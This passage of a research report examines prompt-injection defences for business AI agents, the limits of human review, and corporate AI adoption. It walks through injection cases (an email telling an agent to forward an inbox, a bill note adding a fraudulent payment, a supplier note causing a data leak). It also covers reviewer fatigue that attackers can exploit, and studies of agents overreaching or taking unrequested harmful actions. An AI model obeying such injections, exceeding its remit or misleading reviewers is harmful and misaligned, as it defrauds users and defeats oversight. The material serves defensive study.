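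All the attacks in the table were of one fixed type. This matters less for CaMeL and CapLite, because their protection doesn't depend on the wording of the attack. Progent, DRIFT and AgentSys rely on a model's judgement at some point, so an attacker who adapted to them would probably succeed more often than the attacks in the table did.

### Tasks whose instructions lie in the data

No design with a fixed plan can handle a task that consists of doing what a document says, because nobody can write the plan until the agent has read the document. *ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to do what Alice asked in her email. If the agent may treat the email only as data, it cannot carry out her request.

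Wang and colleagues estimate that 34 of the 41 defences they surveyed can't handle tasks in which the right action depends on what the agent reads. They define such tasks broadly enough to include easier ones that a fixed program can handle, such as copying an amount from a bill or choosing between two steps the user has described. But a fixed program can't take a step that appears only in a document the agent reads.

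Tests that consist mostly of fully specified requests make restricted agents look more useful than they are. Progent barely reduced GPT-4o-mini's utility on AgentDojo, but utility fell below 30% when Wang and colleagues tested Progent with the same model on tasks that depended on what the agent read. The agent with Progent also finished faster than one with no defence, but only because it often gave up early.

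Progent does have a way to handle tasks like Alice's email. In an example by Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. At first the rules allow the agent only to find that email. The list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack account, so the agent needs approval for more tools. One of those emails contains an injection telling the agent to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If the injection fools the model that proposes rule changes, the model asks for approval again, and someone can refuse.

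The approver has to tell the two requests apart, and both came from emails the agent read. On AgentDojo, only 6% of proposed changes needed approval. The share would probably be higher in a job where most instructions arrive in documents.

Another option is to check the reasons for an action. Weng and colleagues built ARGUS, a system that traces each detail of a proposed action back to the passages that support it. It allows the action only if legitimate passages alone justify it and the action stays within the user's original task. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to pay the latest electricity bill, but an attacker has added a note to the bill with instructions to send the same amount to a second account as a service charge. A rule that allows the payment tool would let both payments through, but ARGUS should block the second because only the suspicious note supports it.

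On 40 tasks of this kind, each with eight attacks, ARGUS cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 28.8% to 3.8%. Utility without attacks fell from 92.5% to 87.5%, and the agent used 24% more tokens. DRIFT did worse on the same tasks, with 8.1% of attacks succeeding, 80% utility and almost three times the tokens. But language models decide which passages ARGUS treats as legitimate, so an attacker may be able to fool them. When the attackers knew exactly how ARGUS worked, their success rate rose to 5.9%.

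### General-purpose models and narrow jobs

This limit removes much of what makes a general-purpose model attractive to a company. Conventional software has been able to pay routine invoices for decades, as long as a programmer described every case in advance. A language model can read an unfamiliar letter, work out what the sender wants and find a way to do it. If the company has to fix the possible actions before the model reads the letter, it must again describe cases in advance, and the model no longer decides what to do about the letter.

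Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this loss. They think general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to be able to offer reliable guarantees, and suggest asking instead which useful agents a company can build safely today. They apply their designs to ten cases, including customer service, CV screening and booking travel. Most of these jobs need only a few kinds of action, which the company knows in advance.

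This is a strong reply for much business work. The wholesaler processes 10,000 invoices a month in nearly the same way, so a programmer can write one program, test it on old invoices and have a colleague review it, instead of having a model write a new program for each invoice. That would avoid the faulty programs that lowered CaMeL's performance with small models, and the tokens spent repairing them. The wholesaler would still need a model to read the invoices, since suppliers lay them out in hundreds of different ways.

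The reply is weaker for exceptions, such as an invoice that covers three orders or a letter disputing last month's payment. A general-purpose model would save the most thought on these, but a fixed program has to pass them to a person. If the program covers 95% of the 10,000 invoices that arrive each month, the clerk receives the other 500. The unrestricted agent got just as many wrong, but the clerk didn't know which ones. The model can still misread an amount on any of the 9,500 invoices the program handles.

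## Human review: what it catches and what it costs

Companies that don't trust an agent to work alone usually have a person check what it does. Review helps with both prompt injection and unreliable accuracy, because a clerk who compares a payment with the supplier's record can catch a wrong payment without knowing whether it was a fraud or a mistake. Review also lets the company keep the flexibility it would lose with a fixed program, but it uses the staff time the agent was meant to save.

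A company that can't have people check everything an agent does needs an oversight policy, a rule for which results or actions a person must check. The wholesaler might have a clerk check every payment over $5,000, every new bank account, or every invoice on which the agent reports low confidence. A mistake gets through if the policy doesn't require the clerk to check it, or if the clerk checks it and misses it.

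### Choosing a policy and testing it

In September 2026 Chatrath and colleagues, most of them at the AI data company Scale AI, published READY, a procedure for choosing an oversight policy. A company first sets the share of cases that must be right after any review. It runs the agent on old cases with known answers and uses half of those cases to find the cheapest policy that would have met the target. It then tests that policy unchanged on the other half. If the policy fails, the company can't adjust it and try the same cases again, because a policy tuned to the test may do worse on new work.

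In the simplest kind of policy, a person reviews every case on which the agent's stated confidence is below a threshold. The share of cases that end up right is

$$R = ca + (1-c)h$$

where $c$ is the share of cases the agent handles alone, $a$ is its accuracy on those, and $h$ is the share of reviewed cases that end up right.

The researchers tried READY on clinical audits. In one, the agent reads a patient's record and decides whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. It answers yes, no or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", and states its confidence as a percentage. Sixteen systems each did the same 750 audits, 375 for choosing a policy and 375 for testing it. To pass, a policy had to meet the target even at the low end of its margin of error. To allow for luck, the researchers chose policies that beat the target by five percentage points on the first half.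 With that allowance, 95% of policies passed the test on unseen cases, compared with 46% without it.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were both right on about 73% of audits, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more review to meet a target of 76%, because its confidence was a less reliable guide to its errors. Given one audit that it got right and one that it got wrong, Sonnet 5 was more confident about the right one roughly 68% of the time, and GPT-5.4 roughly 60%. Chance would give 50%, so neither result is impressive, but Sonnet 5's better ranking saves almost 100 reviews in every 1,000 audits.

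Comparing agents at a single target can mislead, because a threshold can only fall between confidence values that the agent uses. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five values in the first half of the cases, and the only threshold that met the 76% target sent every case to a reviewer. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence values separated errors from correct answers better, yet Qwen needed review on 61.9% of cases and MiniMax on 33.9%.

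Choosing cases for review by type can also work as well as choosing them by confidence. The researchers had people review every "indeterminate" verdict, however confident the agent was, along with any other verdict below the confidence threshold, a rule they expected to waste reviewers' time. Averaged over all systems and targets, it needed slightly less review than confidence alone (48.9% against 53.0%), because the agents were often wrong when they called a case indeterminate. If the wholesaler's clerks already know that foreign-currency invoices go wrong most often, that knowledge may be as useful for choosing what to review as the agent's confidence.

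### Harder targets

A target of 76% is only about three points above what the two systems achieved alone, and a hospital that just met it would still get nearly a quarter of its audits wrong. The policies did better than they had to, at an estimated 82.8% for GPT-5.4 and 85.6% for Sonnet 5, but this was partly the result of the built-in allowance. The amount of review rises steeply with the target:

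| Target | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76% right | 39.2% reviewed | 29.6% | 22.4% |
| 80% right | 59.2% | 41.6% | 37.9% |
| 85% right | over 90% | over 90% | over 90% |

Chatrath and colleagues assumed, but did not measure, that reviewers get 90% of their cases right, so no policy could reach a target above 90%. The results depend heavily on this assumption. When they assumed 80% instead, the average share of cases needing review rose from 53.0% to 76.3%, and the highest target that any system could meet while still doing some of the work alone was 77.5%. With perfect reviewers, the average share fell to 38.9%.

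The amount of review also depends on what counts as a right answer. In 21.9% of all runs, the agent's procedure had a serious fault, sometimes even when its verdict was correct. Counting those runs as failures raised the average review rate from 53.0% to 69.8%.

Invoices are easier than clinical audits, so these percentages don't predict the wholesaler's results. But the quality of review matters even more for the wholesaler because its agent is already right on 95% of invoices. If 10% of invoices were still wrong after clerks checked them, having clerks check every invoice would lower accuracy from 95% to 90%.

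### What 1,053 testers approved

In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate model checks the agent's actions. Before making this mode the default, Anthropic measured how well people catch dangerous actions. Through a research firm, it hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked with the agent and approved or refused its commands. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it.

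The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline is an example of approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests after having to approve one after another.

Adding the average tester as a second check would have raised the share of commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because people caught six of the 116 commands that the automatic check let through.

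There are good reasons not to apply the 13.6% to an accounts department. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where a bad command could not damage anything of theirs. A programmer protecting a company's live database would probably be more careful. The test also covered only dangerous computer commands, which a clerk comparing two amounts never has to judge. And Anthropic was testing its own product shortly before making it the default. The gap is large enough that the automatic check probably was better at this task, but how much better it would be elsewhere is uncertain.

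Anthropic's figures from real use suggest a similar problem. Users approve 97% of requests to run a command. This alone proves little, since most commands are harmless, but users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before starting work. People seem to read more carefully when the question is about what they want and comes up less often. Many also avoid the requests altogether by starting with permission checks turned off, as happens in a quarter of interactive sessions.

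Among real sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and people doing riskier work may have preferred to approve each step themselves.

### Why rare errors are hard to catch

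People did much better in an independent study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email and travel. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the actions the job needed.

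Yan's requests described each action in plain language, and with only 18 of them, people had little time to tire. More than one in three of the actions were unwanted, whereas each of Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command in a whole session.

Research on other kinds of checking suggests that people miss a much larger share of errors when errors are rare. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* describes an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people compared pairs of faces. They missed 25% of the mismatches when half the pairs didn't match, but nearly 50% when only a tenth didn't. Other researchers have found the same effect in professionals.

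As a model improves, it makes fewer errors, but people become more likely to miss the ones that remain. A company that adopts a better model therefore can't count on its reviewers to catch the same share of errors. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, participants checked the boxes that a simulated model had drawn around targets in an image. The more accurate the boxes were, the more often people accepted a box around the wrong object. Their overall results still improved because there were fewer errors to catch.

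Large errors don't necessarily stand out either. In the experiment reported in *Putting a human in the loop*, people supervising an algorithm changed 64% of its estimates when the error was small and 60% when it was among the largest quarter. A clerk would probably notice a $1 million payment to a stationery supplier because the clerk knows roughly what stationery costs. On an invoice for something unfamiliar, the clerk may be no more likely to notice a large error than a small one.

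A recent failure can make people more alert, though perhaps not for long. *Looks Fine to Me (2026)* reports that people found and fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when the agent had visibly failed on the task just before, but in only 1 of 11 when it had completed one task correctly in between. These samples are small. People in the study also often remained highly confident after missing a defect, so a company can't rely on its reviewers to report that their attention has slipped.

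The wholesaler can measure its clerks' attention, however. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the reviewer catches. If the wholesaler slipped 100 altered invoices into its clerks' work and they caught half, it would know that their catch rate on such errors was probably between 40% and 60%. It would have to remove the altered invoices before payment. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest giving reviewers breaks, rotating them between tasks, and having them regularly work without AI to keep their skills. They acknowledge that measuring reviewers is workplace surveillance, which an employer could misuse to rate their performance.

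### What the reviewer can see

Sometimes even a careful reviewer can't catch the problem, because the approval request leaves out the information needed to see it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from accounting. A user asks an agent to send an auditor a report containing only summary totals. An injection in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the full invoice records into the report. The agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file has an ordinary name, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

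The researchers tested four designs on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each design. Everyone judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
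| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last design puts the user's original restriction next to a statement of what the action would do, with links to the steps behind it. It cut unsafe approvals by more than half compared with a short description. Most of the gain came from the extra information. Organising it may not have helped further, because the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. People still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, even though half of all the requests they saw were unsafe, and they would probably have done worse if attacks had been rarer.

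At $40 an hour, the extra 17 seconds cost about 19 cents per request. That is trivial for a large payment, but it would add up to nearly $40,000 a month if the wholesaler's clerks had to approve all 200,000 steps the agent takes.

Poor information also contributes to failures outside experiments. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files (2026)* found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported cases of agents mishandling files. In 31 reports, the approval request showed a command but not its effect on the files. In 80, users had chosen to approve everything automatically because they could otherwise face hundreds of requests in a session.

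People are even less likely to notice an attack when they haven't been specifically asked to check an agent's results. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks, such as choosing the best job candidate, and a compromised agent to help. Only 8.6% noticed that something was wrong. Experts did worse than other people in some of the nine scenarios, apparently because they focused on how the agent worked and overlooked what it produced. Warnings helped most when they interrupted the task and made the facts easy to check.

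### Agents that outpace their reviewers

Better requests still leave users with too much to review. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent produces plans, commands and results faster than its user can meaningfully review them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems (2026)* calls the result "oversight saturation" and warns that it can persist for a long time before any particular failure reveals it.

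*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic, describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who often runs three or four agents at once. He left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three finished changes to review in the morning. If the agent had needed his approval for each command, it would have stopped at the first one after he went to bed. Across all use of Claude Code, the agent now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default.

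Reviewing finished work takes far fewer decisions than approving every step, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend it as one way to reduce fatigue. But it suits only work the company can still undo. A programmer can reject a code change the next morning, but the company may not be able to recover a payment sent overnight.

A company can also try to reduce approval requests by having people set rules in advance. Yan tested this with a group who chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. The average number of requests fell from 18.0 to 10.9. But after adjusting for other differences, this group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the agent's unwanted behaviour than people who were asked to approve each action.

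This happened because they rarely committed to a rule. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions the agent asked about. Receiving fewer requests did not make them more careful, at least in such a short session. The result also suggests that employees usually postpone a decision when they can, so a company should set the firm limits itself.

An attacker can exploit tired reviewers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity consider approval fatigue a core weakness. It also cites work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries. The wholesaler's clerks would face the same risk if they relied on summaries written by the agent, since an attacker who controlled the agent through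 an injection could also control its account of its actions.

### The wholesaler's bill

The cost of an oversight policy has three parts: running the agent, paying reviewers, and absorbing the errors that remain. For $N$ invoices a month, the total is

$$C = N\left[k + rv + e(1-sd)L\right]$$

where $k$ is the agent's cost per invoice, $r$ the share that people review, $v$ the cost of a review, and $e$ the agent's error rate. The reviewed invoices contain a share $s$ of all the errors, and reviewers catch a share $d$ of the errors they see. Each remaining error costs $L$.

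Suppose the agent costs $0.10 per invoice, a review costs $4 (six minutes of a clerk's time at $40 an hour), and an average error costs $60 to put right. With 10,000 invoices and 500 errors a month, the wholesaler's options are:

| Policy | Reviews | Cost if reviewers catch every error they see | Cost if they miss half |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | $31,000 | $31,000 |
| Review everything | 10,000 | $41,000 | $56,000 |
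| Review a random 20% | 2,000 | $33,000 | $36,000 |
| Review the 20% that hold 80% of the errors | 2,000 | $15,000 | $27,000 |

Reviewing every invoice costs more than letting the errors through, even with perfect reviewers. It would take 1,000 hours a month, the work of about six full-time clerks, and might save little over entering the invoices by hand. Reviewing a random selection also loses money. Review saves money only if the policy selects invoices much more likely than average to be wrong.

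More precisely, reviewing a group of invoices pays if its error rate $q$ satisfies

$$q > \frac{v}{dL}$$

At these prices, review saves money only when the error rate is above 6.7% if reviewers catch every error, or above 13.3% if they catch half. The average invoice has a 5% chance of being wrong, which is too low. Among the doubtful 20% of invoices, the chance is one in five, so review saves money if clerks catch more than a third of the errors. If they caught only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, the policy would cost about $35,700, more than no review.

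The assumption that 20% of the invoices contain 80% of the errors is optimistic. Chatrath and colleagues' figures for the clinical audits imply that the 29.6% of cases Sonnet 5 sent to review contained only a little over half of its errors. If clerks reviewed 30% of the wholesaler's invoices and those contained 54% of the agent's errors, the monthly cost would be $26,800 with clerks who caught every error in them and $34,900 with clerks who missed half. Before it pays for review, the wholesaler should therefore measure what share of the errors its policy sends to review and what share of those its clerks catch.

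A stricter accuracy standard costs much more. Perfect review of the doubtful 20% leaves 100 errors, so 99% of invoices are right. At 99.9%, only ten errors can remain, so clerks have to find the other 90 among 8,000 invoices that all look fine. If the errors are spread evenly, clerks have to check 7,200 more invoices, which raises the monthly cost from $15,000 to $38,400.

Some rare errors, especially successful attacks, also cost far more than the $60 average. One misdirected payment of $50,000 costs about as much as 833 average errors. A policy based on confidence gives little protection against such attacks, because a hijacked agent can report full confidence.

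The wholesaler therefore needs a separate rule for payments that an attacker would want, however confident the agent is. Suppose 100 invoices a month ask for payment into a new account, and a clerk checks each request by phoning the supplier on a number already on file. At $4 each, the calls cost $400 a month and pay for themselves if they prevent one $50,000 loss in ten years. Some of the companies Vorwerck interviewed have similar rules. An engineer at Gusto, the payroll company, still checks each command by hand when an agent works on live systems, and Garner Health's platform manager doesn't let the automatic check approve messages to other people.

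## What companies deploy, and what they hold back

The engineers at Gusto and Garner Health let agents do most of a job and keep a few risky actions for themselves. Most companies that regularly use agents also reserve some actions for people, and many reserve much more of the work.

### Short runs and fixed steps

The best evidence on working agents still comes from Pan and colleagues, who interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 86 deployed systems in 2025. In 68% of the deployed systems, the agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and in 47% it takes fewer than five. The wholesaler's agent, which takes 20 steps and ends by paying the bill, would be unusual.

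People also do much of the checking. Among those who answered the question about evaluation, 74% have experts, operators or users check the agent's results, and 52% have a language model do it. Respondents could pick several methods, and many use both. Every interviewed team that uses a model as a judge also has people check its judgments. The model scores each result, and experts review those with low scores and a random sample of the rest.

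Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams set the main order of their agent's steps in advance. One AI agent for insurance always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It can decide how to do each step, but it can't change the order. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent ran in an isolated environment with strict automatic tests.

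The prototypes in the survey run for more steps than the deployed systems. Pan and colleagues conclude that teams give up autonomy for reliability as they approach release. The same pattern could appear if short, simple jobs were more likely to reach real users. But the interviewed teams said they limited the number of steps on purpose, partly because the agents' planning was unpredictable.

### Employees first

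The interviewed teams tended to release agents to their own employees first, because errors do less harm there. OpenAI's guide for business leaders describes a global bank that did this. More than 3,000 of its employees in Peru adopted an internal assistant, which cut the average time to handle a query from about seven and a half minutes to one. The bank is now giving ChatGPT to more than 120,000 employees. OpenAI is describing one of its own satisfied customers, so the time saved may not be typical.

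Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had agents that served users at other companies, but they gave those agents less freedom. The agents could search only certain collections of documents, followed a fixed sequence of actions, and needed a person's approval at critical steps.

The teams also barred their agents from some actions. Six gave their agents read-only access. One of these agents investigates faults in live computer systems, writes a report and proposes a repair, which an engineer then carries out. Three other teams kept the agent in an isolated or simulated environment, and one put its own software between the agent and the live systems. Another team gave its agent the same permissions as the employee using it. That team still has trouble because the agent can get round the limits when tools or documents have conflicting permissions.

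### Eleven answers out of 29

When Pan and colleagues asked builders to rank their challenges, 38% put "core technical performance" first, 17% put compliance and user trust first, and 3% put transparency and governance first. The researchers conclude that reliability is the main obstacle to deployment.

The ranking alone is weak evidence for that. Only 29 people with deployed systems answered, so the percentages represent eleven people, five people and one person, and the true figure for the 38% category could be anywhere from about 23% to 56%. That category is also broad, covering speed, scale and computing resources as well as reliability. The interviews are better evidence. Several teams had no test set that covered their work, so experts had to review results while the team built one. Others found that errors increased as tasks became more complex, especially when the agent had to combine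 different kinds of data.

The ranking shows even less about prompt injection, because the survey grouped defence against manipulation with testing and with connecting the agent to older systems. None of the three percentages measures that defence on its own. In the interviews, teams said they put correctness ahead of security and that restricting the agent solved most security problems.

Prompt injection can hold these teams back even if they don't report it as a challenge. A team whose agent can't make payments has no reason to mention fraudulent payments, but it still has to employ someone to handle payments. The restrictions may also protect less than the teams think. An agent that can only read may still leak what it reads, as EchoLeak showed, and 69% of the systems whose builders answered a question about data retrieve confidential information.

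### Projects that ended early

Pan and colleagues studied deployed systems. The 86 would not include a company that dropped an agent project after an injection succeeded, or one that never started. The study is therefore good evidence of how companies cope with the two weaknesses, but it can't show how many gave up because of them.

The same problem affects *The Enterprise AI Playbook* (Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson, 2026), a Stanford study of 51 deployments that had produced measurable value. It reports that security did not end any of the projects, but a project that security had ended would not have been in the sample. The researchers acknowledge this bias and tried to reduce it by asking every company about earlier failures.

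In 61% of cases, the company had already had at least one AI project fail. These projects typically failed because the company had applied AI to a procedure that was already broken, or because technical staff had led the project without anyone from the business side. Wherever the researchers could identify who sponsored the failed and the successful attempt, the same executive had sponsored both. Companies often try again after abandoning a pilot, so a count of abandoned pilots overstates how many have given up.

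The best-known figure on the subject comes from a 2025 report by MIT's NANDA initiative, which concluded that 95% of generative AI pilots had no measurable financial impact. Critics objected that the sample was small and that a pilot without a quick, measured effect on profit has not necessarily failed. The report also attributed the results to poor integration into people's work rather than the quality of the models, so even if the figure is right, it is weak evidence about the effects of inaccuracy or prompt injection. It describes the tools of early 2025 and is now mainly of historical interest. Another figure, published by the research firm Gartner in the summer of 2025, is a forecast that companies would scrap over 40% of agent projects by 2027.

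Official figures on abandonment are older still. Schneider (2024) reported for the Associated Press that about 14% of American firms using AI did not expect to keep using it in the near future. The government researchers who produced the figure thought some of these firms might only have been experimenting.

### What the official statistics count

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% of American businesses used AI between December 2025 and May 2026. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share was 37%. TechInformed, citing a government working paper, reports a national share of just over 21% in the second quarter of 2026. In the European Union, 20% of businesses with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*.

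These figures include every kind of AI, and a firm counts as a user whether it drafts advertisements with a chatbot or lets an agent run its purchasing. They also depend heavily on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked about AI used "in producing goods or services". It now asks about AI used in any business function, so older American figures aren't comparable with newer ones.

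Surveys of workers give a higher figure than surveys of firms. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, compares the 18% of firms using AI at the end of 2025 with the 41% of people who reported using generative AI for work. Part of the gap arises because large firms use AI more and employ more people. Weighting firms by their number of employees raises the 18% to 32%, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper.

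The same paper, by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), has better evidence on how deeply firms use AI. It draws on answers from about 117,000 businesses, although only around a tenth of those asked replied. Of the firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions. The most common were sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%), and the least common were production, distribution and sourcing. Only 10.1% of American firms using AI said it had replaced a task an employee used to do, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*.

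We would expect roughly this pattern if companies were willing to let AI write but not act. Someone usually reads a marketing text or a strategy paper before it has any effect, while an error in purchasing can send money or goods to the wrong place. But language models may also be more useful in marketing than in a warehouse.

### The reasons firms give

The Census Bureau asked firms that did not plan to use AI in the next six months why not. Smith's *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses* reports the answers for that state, which closely matches the country on the survey's main measures. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, asked a similar question of firms that had considered AI but were not using it. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, by the AI Council at the Bulgarian chamber of commerce (BCCI), reports Eurostat's results for 2025. In both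 surveys, firms could give more than one reason.

| Reason | North Carolina firms with no plans to use AI | EU firms that considered AI and don't use it |
|---|---|---|
| Not applicable or not useful | 63% | 18% |
| Lack of knowledge or expertise | 22% | 70% |
| Privacy, data protection or security | 22% | 53% |
| Unclear legal consequences | no figure | 54% |

The columns differ so much mainly because the surveys covered different firms. The American column includes many small businesses that never saw a use for AI. The European one covers only firms that had considered using it, about 11% of those in the survey's scope. *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports the same European survey as shares of all firms, which makes every obstacle look minor. Among companies with more than 250 employees, for instance, 10.3% cited a lack of expertise and 9.3% cited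 privacy.

Neither survey can show how much the two weaknesses matter. None of the eight reasons for not using AI that Markeviciute lists from the Eurostat survey is that AI makes mistakes or that an attacker could control it. A manager who turned AI down for either reason would have had to choose another, perhaps legal uncertainty. The American survey combines security with privacy in one option, and most people who choose it are probably thinking of what happens to the data they type in. A study of euro-area firms, which Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) reported in August, has the same gap. Firms that used little or no AI most often cited a lack of skills, followed by privacy, ethics and compatibility with existing systems.

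A survey by the consultancy McKinsey comes closer, because it covered which risks companies were working to reduce. Pereira and colleagues cite its finding that 51% were working on cybersecurity, and that only inaccuracy was a more common answer. So companies do worry about both weaknesses, or at least about the broader risks that include them. But a company working to reduce a risk has usually decided to use the technology despite it.

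Surveys by security firms deserve less weight. The Hacker News' *How to Secure Enterprise AI* (2026) promotes a guide by the security company Sygnia, which surveyed 600 senior IT and security leaders. It reports that 73% of security decision makers thought their organisation would not be fully ready for a significant cyberattack if one happened tomorrow. But the question was about cyberattacks in general, and Sygnia sells help with responding to them.

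### Data, integration and reluctant lawyers

The main rival explanation for slow adoption is that the models are good enough but companies aren't ready to use them. When Pereira and colleagues asked what had been hardest about each project, the answer in 77% of cases was persuading people to change how they worked, improving the data, or redesigning a procedure.

One of their cases is a real counterpart to the wholesaler. An American logistics company receives over 100,000 repair invoices a year by email, fax and telephone, and had seven full-time employees processing them. When it brought in a model to read the invoices, the company found it had 750 invoice templates, most of them near-duplicates that nobody had ever reviewed. Its specialists also had to check thousands of the model's results on top of their normal work and explain every mistake.

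The templates would have needed sorting out with any model, but explaining thousands of mistakes was necessary only because the model made them. Much of what companies call integration work probably also consists of dealing with the model's mistakes, so the rival explanation overlaps with the problem of accuracy.

The evidence on staff resistance shows the overlap more clearly. Legal, personnel, risk and compliance departments were the most frequent source of resistance (35%), ahead of the system's intended users (23%). The lawyers worried about liability, while the users were accustomed to software that gives the same answer every time and distrusted a system that didn't. Fear of losing jobs came up in only two cases. Resistance among ordinary employees may be broader than these successful projects suggest. *Why your employees aren't using AI* (Jones, 2026) reports a Gallup survey in which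 nearly half of the workers who don't use AI had ethical objections or concerns about privacy and security.

Unclear returns are another obstacle. In April 2026, Ron Jarmin, a senior Census Bureau official, called the evidence on AI and productivity "sparse and niche" in *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics*. Having people review the models' output also reduces the returns.

Adoption rates suggest that prompt injection and unreliable accuracy seldom keep companies from using AI altogether. Finance and insurance firms have more to lose from an error than most, yet 33.9% of them used AI in May 2026, compared with 19.8% of all American firms and about 14% of retailers. Banks have a lot of text to process and can afford specialists, which seems to outweigh the greater risk.

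The other evidence is that firms have lately been using AI about as much as they planned to. The Federal Reserve (2026) noted that over 20% of American firms expected to use it in the first half of 2026, and just over 21% were doing so by the second quarter. If errors or attacks had regularly stopped firms from adopting AI, actual use should have fallen short of their plans. This evidence is weak, because firms that already distrusted the technology would not have planned to use it, and new adopters may have replaced firms that gave up.

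### Automatic checks as the default

Companies have loosened control the most in programming. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Adobe, Nuro, Gusto and Garner Health had already made it their default, in Garner Health's case for all 550 employees. At Adobe, agents build and check the pricing and promotion pages for more than 90 countries, and engineers review the finished changes. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, also has a model review agents' actions. Only a small share of actions reach that model, because lists of permitted commands and isolated environments handle many of the others.

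Large organisations are moving more slowly. In August, customers on Anthropic's enterprise plan and those using Claude through cloud providers still had to turn on auto mode themselves. Anthropic wanted to give administrators time to review the change and planned to make auto mode the default for these customers within about a month. In late October, it extended auto mode to most of its other apps for smaller customers, but still told enterprise administrators it would email them before changing their organisations' default. Administrators can require auto mode for everyone or turn it off.

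Keen users restrict their agents too. Kai Zhou, the Nuro engineer who leaves agents running overnight, told Vorwerck that he uses auto mode for all his own programming. But when the agent reviews a colleague's code, he reads the review before it goes out. Nuro's engineers also block the most dangerous commands, such as those that delete whole folders. Anthropic chose these companies as examples, so they are probably among its most satisfied customers.

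*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) examined about a million actions by Anthropic customers' agents. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. Nearly half were in software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Programming is somewhat overrepresented because a coding agent takes many small actions to finish one job. Claude classified the actions and had no access to any review that took place outside the agent's own records.

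People give agents more freedom as they get used to them. New users of Claude Code let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users, so they are still paying attention.

Anthropic describes a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. Part of its evidence is that the longest uninterrupted runs grew steadily between October 2025 and January 2026, without jumping when a better model came out, which suggests that trust and habit matter. Anthropic also compares those runs, of around 45 minutes, with an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But METR's estimate is for a 50% success rate. It is sensible for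 a company not to leave an agent alone with a job the agent will fail half the time, and the part of the gap that comes from such caution will close only when the agent succeeds more consistently.

### Which errors a company can catch and undo

Programmers were the first to use agents widely, and they know the technology well, but their work also suits it. Kinds of work differ in how soon an error comes to light and in whether the company can still reverse it:

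| Work | How an error comes to light | Whether the company can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Automatic tests, often within minutes | Usually, until the change goes live |
| Customer service | A complaint, if the customer makes one | Often, at the price of a refund or an apology |
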